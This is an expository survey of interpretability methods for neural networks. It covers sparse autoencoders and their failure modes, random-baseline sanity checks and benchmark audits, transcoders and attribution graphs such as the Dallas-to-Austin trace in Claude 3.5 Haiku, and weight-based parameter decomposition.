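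Feature absorption has a similar cause. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, one feature stands for "begins with e" and another for "elephant". Both should be active on the word "elephant", and if their directions are perpendicular, the sparsity penalty is 2. A single direction that combines them reduces the penalty to √2, or about 1.41. The SAE can therefore store "begins with e" inside its elephant feature, and the general feature then stays inactive on that word. A researcher who relies on the general feature to detect words beginning with e will miss "elephant". Its top-activating examples won't reveal the problem, because they only show where the feature is active.

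As dictionaries grow, broad features split into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. A small dictionary may have one feature for cats, while a larger one has separate features for Siamese cats, Persian cats and Maine Coons. Researchers disagree about whether this is a problem, since the narrower features may be just as real, but the list of features does depend on the dictionary size the researcher chose. At the extreme, a dictionary could hold one entry per data point, which would reconstruct the activations exactly without explaining them.

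### Variants and larger models

Several variants replace the sparsity penalty with a more direct limit. TopK keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero, so it doesn't shrink the entries it keeps. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch, so one input can use more than k features and another fewer. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. If the threshold is 0.3, an entry of 0.5 passes through unchanged and an entry of 0.2 becomes zero. None of these variants removes the advantage of merging features, because a merged feature still uses one nonzero entry instead of two.

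Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, aim to keep broad features intact. They arrange the dictionary in nested groups, and each group has to rebuild the activation without the features outside it. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) used a version with 16,384 features whose smallest group has 512. The next group contains those 512 and another 1,024, and so on up to the full dictionary. The smallest group has little room for features as specific as elephants or Siamese cats, so its features have to be general.

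By 2024, researchers had trained SAEs on models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. One way to check such an SAE is to replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure how much worse the model performs. According to Sharkey and colleagues, with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power. Much of the reconstruction error's direction and size can be predicted from the original activation, so the SAE systematically misses some structure.

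Bigger dictionaries reduce the error but take more memory and compute. A dictionary with 73,728 features for a layer of 2,304 neurons has about 340 million weights, and Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, has 26 such layers. The features an SAE learns also depend on its training text. SAEs trained on general text usually lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats have one.

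### A test with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features in a language model, so it is hard to check whether an SAE has found them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by generating artificial activations from features they had chosen themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation vector as a sum:

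x = Σ_i b_i · c_i · f_i

Here f_i is the direction of feature i, b_i is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not, and c_i is its strength. On average, 20 features were active at a time. In one version of the data, all features were equally common. In a more realistic version, the most common were active about once in 16 samples and the rarest about once in 300,000.

They trained four variants (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) and gave each the correct dictionary size and the correct average number of active features. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average. They measured recovery by comparing each true feature with the closest learned direction.

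When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a learned counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. With unequal frequencies, all four variants explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Recovery favors common features because a feature that appears once in 300,000 samples barely affects the average error.

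Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter limit. TopK allows exactly 20 active features for every sample, while BatchTopK and JumpReLU control only the average, so they can use 30 for one sample and 10 for another. This flexibility gives them more ways to reach a low error with the wrong directions. TopK's limit therefore seems to help even though it matches the data less closely, since the number of active features in the data varies from sample to sample.

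The explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it separately. TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active features, the average cosine similarity between true features and their closest matches was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others.

The artificial data are simpler than a real network's activations because the features are independent of each other, and Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder. But their test is already harder than the real case in one respect, because it has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, or one for every five. Their SAEs for a real model typically used 160 features in 2,304 dimensions, or about one for every 14. Still, TopK's near-perfect result shows that the version with equal frequencies was solvable, and the other three variants had good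 explained variance even though they failed.

### Autoencoders with random parts

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. If a benchmark measures how well an SAE has learned the features, it should give the partly random ones much lower scores. There were three kinds:

- With a frozen decoder, the feature directions are random and never change, but the encoder still learns when to activate them.
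- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine what each feature responds to, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

They trained these on 500 million tokens of web text and scored them on explained variance, interpretability, probing and causal editing. Interpretability was how well a language model could predict a feature's activity from a short description. Probing measured how well the single best feature identified a concept such as positive sentiment, where 0.5 is chance. For causal editing, they swapped feature activations between words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

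The paper's headline figures are close. The random baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But these figures don't all belong to the same baseline, as the results for BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B show:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
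| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on causal editing but not on probing, and the frozen decoder did the reverse. Across two models, three layers and two variants, the trained SAEs beat the frozen versions by a statistically significant margin in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, which is more often than chance would explain.

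The soft-frozen decoder is also not fully random, because its directions can turn partly towards true features. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to something perpendicular to that point. In 2,304 dimensions, nearly every true feature is almost perpendicular to a random starting point, so a soft-frozen direction can turn about 37 of the 90 degrees towards one. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the chance of a given feature having a similarity of at least 0.8 to any starting point is practically zero, but this doesn't rule out partial alignment. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.31 to a perpendicular feature, the probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the causal editing score from 0.728 to 0.681.

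Interpretability and probing scores both depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. An SAE with random directions and a trained encoder can therefore have sensible features by these measures. The relevant baseline is the frozen encoder, which did clearly worse. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on interpretability, and its probing score was 0.638.

The trained SAEs did learn something, but the benchmarks are much too easy to score well on. On probing, a frozen encoder achieves more than half of the trained SAE's improvement over chance, probably because some of its 73,728 random features happen to correlate with almost any concept. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned something unless a random baseline scores much lower. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training such baselines alongside every new kind of SAE, and they describe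 their results as a criticism of current evaluation rather than of SAEs themselves.

TopK had no special advantage on real activations, where its frozen versions were again competitive. The paper concludes that TopK's success on artificial data was an artefact of the simple setup. That may be right, but the two experiments measured different things. The artificial test counted recovered features, while the real one used benchmark scores that barely change when the features are random. TopK could therefore be recovering more of the real features without scoring any better.

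### Features of the text or features of the model

Another test randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. Although these transformers had learned nothing, the features were about as interpretable as those from trained models, and other quality measures were also broadly similar.

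In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter reports that several interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the automatic method for describing and scoring features. The commenter wasn't surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model. Even a random network gives different words different activations, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to one word or a group of similar words. Its top-activating examples will look convincing, as a row of goldfinches chosen by raw pixels does, because they show a real pattern in the data, whether or not the network has learned to use it.

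Defenders of SAEs can still argue that SAE features are better units than neurons. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which the features were more likely than single neurons to have one meaning. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found no consistent gain from adding SAEs to simpler methods on practical tasks.

### How reliable the benchmarks are

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six evaluations from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. It repeated each test on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked the scores as SAEs trained, and checked three of the methods against an artificial model with 16,384 known features.

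Two evaluations failed badly. Spurious correlation removal measures whether switching off certain features makes a biased classifier less biased. Chanin tested a perfect SAE, built directly from the true features, and it scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether switching off the features for one category leaves classifiers for other categories unharmed. When he switched off many features at once, scores on both tests fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better.

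Probing did better. The most reliable version used 113 datasets instead of 5, and its scores hardly differed between repeated runs on the same SAE. On the artificial model, probing scores generally rose with the true quality of an SAE, but they reached a ceiling early. With 16 features allowed per probe, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 at detecting single features, even though the average similarity between learned and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

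Comparisons between similar SAEs were the least informative. Chanin trained four closely related Matryoshka variants three times each, and the differences between variants exceeded random variation on only 7 of 34 measures. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, which Korznikov and colleagues had shown to be a poor guide to the features. On several of the other measures, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. A small improvement reported from a single run may therefore be due only to the random seed.

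Chanin couldn't check interpretability scores or causal editing against the artificial model because both need real language, so nobody has validated them this way. They are also two of the measures on which Korznikov and colleagues' baselines came close to trained SAEs.

### Whether the same features come back

If SAEs discover features that are really in the network, two training runs should find mostly the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of those features between runs. Ordinary ReLU SAEs were more consistent than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features that the model uses.

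The stability of features can depend heavily on k. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three TopK SAEs for each of three values of k on a layer of Pythia-70m, a very small language model. They counted a feature as stable if both other runs contained a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 64% of features were stable with k = 64 and 56% with k = 128, but only 3% with k = 256. Most features with k = 256 were almost never active, but even among the others only about 16% were stable. The layer has 512 neurons, so 256 active features may not be sparse enough to determine the directions.

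For k = 64 and k = 128, the stable features seem to be the same across runs, since they were active on the same words, with a median correlation of 0.90. Features with close neighbours in the dictionary reappeared more often than isolated ones, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated features to be the most stable. The runs processed the same text in the same order, which probably made their features easier to match.

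More training data helps, although the usual scores don't show it. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features with a close match in the larger run rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already near the 500-million-token level with far less data. More data didn't reliably reduce absorption, as one would expect if the loss itself favours absorption.

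A looser criterion makes the agreement look much better than it is. At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder gave the same counterpart for two thirds of the features, but a feature and its counterpart could have quite different meanings. In one pair from a ReLU SAE, the feature in the smaller run responded to medical topics, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code. Pairs with very similar directions were more reliable. For example, both features in one such pair responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

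In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature recurred across runs. Most features appeared in nearly every run or in almost none, and the average recurrence rate was about 75%. This doesn't contradict Paulo and Belrose's 30%, because the two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules.

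The unstable features mattered less. They were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones to make up for the difference in frequency. Switching off the unstable features still degraded the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than switching off the stable ones.

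The unstable features changed direction from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. Suppose a network represents the months as points on a circle. The circle lies in a plane, and many different sets of directions describe that plane equally well. Which directions an SAE learns is then partly a matter of chance, so one SAE might have a feature for spring and another a feature for April to June, even though both have found the same circle.

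This supports explaining the network with groups of features, or keeping only the features that recur in many runs. Gerasimov and colleagues built a new dictionary from such recurring features, and after brief further training it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary. But a stable feature may not be one the network uses, because every run has the same training goal. The merged direction (0.5, 0.87) lowers the sparsity penalty whatever the starting weights are, so it could appear in every run.

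## Tracing how features combine to produce an output

Suppose the features active on the birdwatcher's photograph are "wing bar", "red face" and "thistle". This list does not show whether the thistle raised the goldfinch score, lowered it or made no difference. It also does not show whether the wing bar affected the score directly or through a "finch" feature in a later layer. Two networks could have the same active features and combine them differently, so an account of the decision must also describe how the features affect the output and each other.

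### Decomposing contributions instead of activations

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) describes contribution decomposition (CODEC), which trains a sparse autoencoder on how much each neuron contributed to an output score, instead of on how active it was. A neuron's activity and contribution can differ even in sign. At (3, 1), for example, the toy network's second hidden neuron is active but lowers the score.

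CODEC estimates contributions with integrated gradients. This method averages the slope of the score over several steps between a baseline and the actual input, then multiplies that average by the change in activation. Melander and colleagues calculated contributions to the highest-scoring label for each of 50,000 photographs, using the image network ResNet-50. They added up the contributions within each channel, a set of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of the image. The autoencoder then found "modes", groups of channels that tend to contribute together. This analysis used only positive contributions.

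Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes that best matched the label "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other labels largely unaffected. Across all 1,000 labels, modes found from contributions identified the necessary channels more reliably than modes found from activations.

The contribution modes also correlated better with the labels, but this is weaker evidence than the ablations. CODEC computes each contribution towards the label the network chose, so information about that label is already in the autoencoder's training data. The ablations, however, worked less well on a vision transformer. CODEC also measures effects only on the final score, so it doesn't show how the channels in one layer activate those in the next.

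### Replacing a layer with a transcoder

Tracing the effect of one feature on another is difficult because of the neurons between them. In a transformer, attention layers alternate with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which are small feedforward networks that process each token separately. Both kinds of layer add their outputs to a running vector called the residual stream. A feature before an MLP can affect a feature after it through thousands of neurons, and the effect depends on which of them are on. Even in the toy network, a small increase in x1 raises y by the same amount if the second neuron is on and by twice as much if it is off.

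An effect measured on one input may not hold on another. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature. A test on one sentence can't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature.

Their solution is to replace the MLP with a transcoder. A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but its target is the MLP's output instead of its own input:

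L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ · Σ_j |z_j|

Here x is the MLP's input and TC(x) is the transcoder's output. The sparsity penalty is the same as before. A feature's encoder direction determines when it is active, and it adds its decoder direction to the residual stream. The direct contribution of feature i to the input of a later feature j at the same token is

z_i · (d_i · e_j)

where z_i is the first feature's activation, d_i is its decoder direction and e_j is the second feature's encoder direction. Suppose d_i = (0.6, 0.8) and e_j = (1, 0.5). Their dot product is 0.6·1 + 0.8·0.5 = 1, so an activation of 2 contributes 2 and an activation of 0.5 contributes 0.5. The activation changes with the prompt, but the connection between the features does not.

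These fixed connections can show what a feature does before anyone looks at examples. In GPT2-small, the tokens most strongly connected to one feature were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are parts of European surnames, mostly Polish. Transcoder features are also about as readable as those of sparse autoencoders. Without knowing which method each feature came from, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features.

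### From a prompt to an attribution graph

At the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed this approach into a way of drawing the computation behind a single output. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} · a_k

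Here a_k holds the feature activations at layer k, and ŷ_ℓ is the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ. Models often repeat the same feature over many layers, and one cross-layer feature can replace the whole chain. On a prompt with an analogy about capitals, using cross-layer features shortened the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

Replacing every MLP in this way produces a replacement model, but its errors build up from layer to layer. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add an error term equal to whatever the transcoder missed. If an MLP outputs 5 and the transcoder predicts 4.6, the error term is 0.4. They also freeze the attention weights and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their values for that prompt. They call the corrected version the local replacement model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that it behaves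 identically to the original only on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the features are right.

With these parts frozen, the input to each feature is the sum of effects from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and error terms. Each effect becomes an arrow, or edge, in an attribution graph. Its strength is the source's activation times the weight of the connection. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 1.5 from "Texas", 0.9 from "say a capital", 0.3 from "Dallas" and 0.3 from error terms. Its total input is 3, half of it from "Texas".

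The full graph can have millions of edges, so the next step is to prune it. The algorithm ignores the sign of each edge, converts its size into a share of the receiving feature's input, multiplies the shares along each path, and adds the results. If "Dallas" supplies 60% of the input to "Texas" and 10% of the input to "say Austin", and "Texas" supplies 50% of the input to "say Austin", then the total influence of "Dallas" on "say Austin" is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4. The default setting keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically removes about nine nodes in ten, but hundreds often remain.

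### How Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have produced this answer in two steps, first identifying Texas as the state and then retrieving its capital, or through a memorised direct link between Dallas and Austin.

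The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. They labelled the features in the pruned graph, mainly by looking at texts that activated them, and grouped features with similar roles into "supernodes". In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" activates "Texas" and "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both raise the score for "Austin", partly through "say Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", so the graph contains both the two-step route and a shortcut.

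To test the diagram, Lindsey and colleagues changed these features in the original model. Inhibiting "Dallas" reduced the activity of "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

They then ran the same analysis on a prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of "California" features. When they inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento".

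Some of the agreement between the graph and the experiment is automatic, because the intervention holds MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer. This guarantees that direct effects on features before that layer match the graph. The answer "Sacramento" is better evidence because it comes from the original model, while the graph, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, primarily explains the substitute. If the substitute had misrepresented the computation, its predictions would tend to fail in the original model.

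The swap is strong evidence that later layers can produce a state's capital from the state. It doesn't measure how much the original answer depended on "Texas" and how much on the shortcut. The interventions were also stronger than switching features off. Researchers often have to set features to negative multiples of their original activations before the output changes, possibly because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

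For 36 + 59, Haiku's graph contains one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. These results support the idea that the pathways are separate, but the graph doesn't predict exactly what happens when one is disturbed.

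### How closely the substitute matches the model

Without error terms, the largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Haiku, the model in the Dallas example, the error was 21.7%, even with an average of 235 active features per token.

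Ameisen and colleagues also ablated the features in graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of the ablation, where 1 would mean a perfect match in order. One layer after a disturbance, the changes in the substitute model and the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

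Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and they call their published examples a biased sample of successes. The Dallas case is one of those successes, so it shows what the method can reveal but isn't a typical result.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) let other groups draw these graphs for openly available models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output traceable all the way back to the prompt. Completeness gives partial credit for explaining the inputs to important nodes. Both measure how much of the graph consists of features instead of error terms, so a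 high score doesn't prove that the original model uses the same steps.

Errors also accumulate in other kinds of model. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), an image model performed almost as well as normal when transcoders replaced its late layers, but worse when they replaced every layer for all tokens.

### What the graphs leave out

Because the attention weights are frozen, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph for the answer "B" led back to a feature that is active on tokens after "(b)". It left out the main step, which was identifying 1945 as the correct answer.

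*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, fills this gap. It explains attention patterns by the interactions between features and adds this information to the graphs. An attention weight depends on both the token that receives information and the token that supplies it, so the explanation involves pairs of features, and there are very many possible pairs.

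Error terms leave a different gap because they affect later features but the graph has no arrows into them, so any path traced back to one stops there. When Haiku refused a scrambled-text request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, although an answer may depend on one feature having suppressed another.

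Researchers who group features by hand make choices that the scores don't measure. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because the transcoder had split "say 'during'" into narrower features. A researcher has to decide which of these belong together, and another might group them differently. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce this work, but in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), human experts still derive the final circuit.

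### A different route to the same output

The most serious problem is that a transcoder can match every MLP output while computing it differently from the original model. Suppose the original model uses "Dallas" to activate "Texas" in one layer, then "Texas" to activate "Austin" in the next. A cross-layer transcoder could use a single "Dallas" feature that adds "Texas" to the first layer's output and "Austin" to the second's. All the outputs would be correct, but the graph would omit the step from "Texas" to "Austin". The sparsity penalty can favour this solution because it needs one active feature instead of two.

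*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small artificial model whose true computation is known. The transcoders represented multi-step chains as sums of single steps while still matching the model's behaviour. The shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" could therefore be a real shortcut in Haiku or an artifact of the transcoder. The two-step route is less likely to be an artifact, because this kind of error omits intermediate steps rather than adding them.

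*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares 13 openly available transcoders with the neurons they replace. It found many features that closely matched a single neuron in both their encoder and decoder directions. These "neuron features" were a small part of most dictionaries but often accounted for about half of all feature activations in late layers.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and trained a linear correction for their combined output. The resulting model matched the original's predictions more closely than a model with transcoders did, although the neurons reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Without the correction, the neurons did badly, as Ameisen and colleagues had also found. Some of the advantage may come from training the correction partly to match the original model's predictions, which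 the usual transcoder loss doesn't reward.

The slopes of a transcoder provide more direct evidence of whether it computes its output as the MLP does. If it does, a small change in the input should have a similar effect on both. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that most of this agreement came from neuron features. The other features were also less likely to reappear when they trained another transcoder. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the second run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. But with a million features, neuron features made up only about half of the 22,000 matches, so larger transcoders seem to learn other stable features.

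Transcoders still represent some things that neurons don't. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it. The feature was most active on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, and the neuron almost never was. Neuron features are also much rarer in early layers, so a graph of raw neurons is a more plausible alternative near the output than near the input.

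## Splitting a network's weights into components

Parameter decomposition avoids the mismatch between a transcoder and the original model by splitting the model's own weights instead of training a substitute. It looks for simple pieces that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed on any one input.

The toy network's first layer, which computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, is small enough to split by hand. One way is to group the weights by input. Piece A holds the two weights from x1, so it adds x1 to both neurons' sums. Piece B holds the two weights from x2, so it adds x2 to the first sum and subtracts it from the second. For the input (3, 0), piece B contributes nothing, so removing it leaves the output at 3.

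Another option is to split the weights by neuron, with one piece for each. For (3, 0), both neurons are on and both affect the output, so the network needs both pieces. The best split depends on the data as well as the weights. Splitting by input is better if most inputs have only one nonzero number, but splitting by neuron needs fewer pieces if both numbers are usually positive and x2 is usually larger, because the second neuron is then usually off.

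### From full-size components to rank-one pieces

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) sets out three requirements for splitting a network's weights into components. The components should sum to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any input, and each should be simple. Suppose a network has learned that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may belong to many neurons in several layers, but a single component could hold them all. Removing that component should change the output only on inputs where the network uses the fact.

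Attribution-based parameter decomposition gives every component as many weights as the whole network. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then adds up the k components with the highest estimates and trains this partial network to reproduce the original output. A second loss keeps the sum of all the components close to the original weights, and a third penalises components that use more directions or layers than necessary.

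The method recovered the expected components, with small errors, in three toy networks. It was impractical for much larger networks because 100 components take about 100 times as much memory as the network. Researchers also had to choose k in advance, and gradients often poorly predict the effect of removing a component.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) addressed all three problems. To save memory, the method splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, a rank-one piece takes 2,000 numbers to store instead of a million. Each piece computes a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, then adds a multiple of a fixed direction to the layer's outputs. The weights in the sum form its read direction, and the fixed direction is its write direction. In the toy network, piece A has the read direction (1, 0) and the write direction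 (1, 1).

They replaced both k and the gradient estimates with a learned number between 0 and 1, the causal importance of each piece on each input. An importance of 1 means the piece has to stay, and 0 means removing any part of it should leave the output unchanged. During training, they multiplied each piece by a random number between its importance and 1, and penalised any difference from the original output. They also penalised high importances, so an importance stays high only if lowering it would damage the output.

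One test network represented five features in two dimensions. The method could use up to 20 pieces but used five, one per feature. The pieces' directions matched the true ones almost perfectly and their lengths were within 1% of the true values, whereas the earlier method had shrunk them by about 10%. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey then inserted a matrix that copied the two-dimensional activations. The method split this matrix into two pieces, the fewest that can add up to it. A transcoder could have kept splitting the same copying step into narrower features.

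Even for a toy network, the right decomposition can be uncertain. One such network used 50 neurons to compute 100 functions. The January method split its output matrix into about 100 components, roughly one per function. The June method instead found 50 pieces that always work together and so amount to a single component. Bushnaq and colleagues think the June result is correct and attribute the January result to a badly chosen k. But they weren't sure beforehand which result to expect, so this part of the test confirms the June method less clearly than the five-feature network does.

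### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete, though small, language model. Their method is adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ_c u_c · v_cᵀ + Δ

Here v_c is the read direction of piece c, u_c is its write direction, and Δ is whatever the pieces miss. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that share neurons.

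A second network looks at the model's activations and predicts the causal importance g_c of every piece at every token. Each piece then gets a mask, the number that multiplies it:

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) · r_c

The number r_c can be anything from 0 to 1. If a piece has an importance of 1, its mask is always 1. If its importance is 0.4, the mask can be anything from 0.4 to 1, and if its importance is 0, anything from 0 to 1. The remainder Δ always has an importance of 0, so the model should also work without it.

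Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

- The stochastic reconstruction loss picks each r_c at random and measures how far the masked model's predictions are from the original's. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions.
- The adversarial reconstruction loss uses the same measure, but an optimiser searches for the values of r_c that make the predictions as different as possible.
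- The importance loss adds up |g_c|^p over all pieces and averages over tokens, which keeps the number of important pieces low. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the loss gradually comes closer to counting the pieces in use.
- The frequency loss multiplies each term |g_c|^p by log2(1 + F_c), where F_c is the sum of |g_c|^p for that piece over the whole batch. It penalises pieces that matter on many tokens.
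- The remainder loss is the average squared size of the entries in Δ.

The frequency loss is needed because a rank-one piece can still combine two unrelated jobs. For example, one job might use positive values of the piece's weighted sum and the other negative values. Suppose such a piece has an importance of 1 on eight tokens, four for each job. Splitting it into two pieces, one for each job, doesn't change the importance loss, because there are still eight uses in total. The frequency loss, before averaging, falls from 8 · log2(9) ≈ 25.4 to 2 · 4 · log2(5) ≈ 18.6, so training favours the split.

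### Why every allowed combination has to work

Suppose piece C adds 5 to the goldfinch score for the birdwatcher's photograph and piece D subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged. A test that removes all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once would therefore accept an importance of 0 for both, although each has a large effect.

VPD's masks can also remove one piece and keep the other. If both importances are 0, removing C and keeping D lowers the score by 5. If only C's importance is raised to 1, removing D still raises the score by 5. The score stays the same under every allowed mask only if both importances are 1.

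Random masks show only part of the damage. If the masks for C and D are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the score changes by about 1.7 on average, compared with 5 in the worst case. With thousands of pieces, random masks are very unlikely to come close to the worst combination. Bushnaq and colleagues found that, without the adversarial loss, an optimiser could choose masks that made the reconstruction worse than random.

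Testing all combinations also rules out a decomposition that only memorises the training data. Such a decomposition could have one piece per training input, built to give the right output on that input, plus a final piece that makes the sum equal the original weights. If the test kept only the piece for the current input, every output would be correct, but the pieces would not explain how the network works. When pieces for other inputs can also stay on, in any combination, they interfere and make the outputs wrong.

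The same requirement would allow researchers to combine explanations. If one set of pieces explains the goldfinch photographs and another explains the siskin photographs, a network with both sets should still classify both birds correctly. Without the requirement, each explanation might hold only while the other set is switched off.

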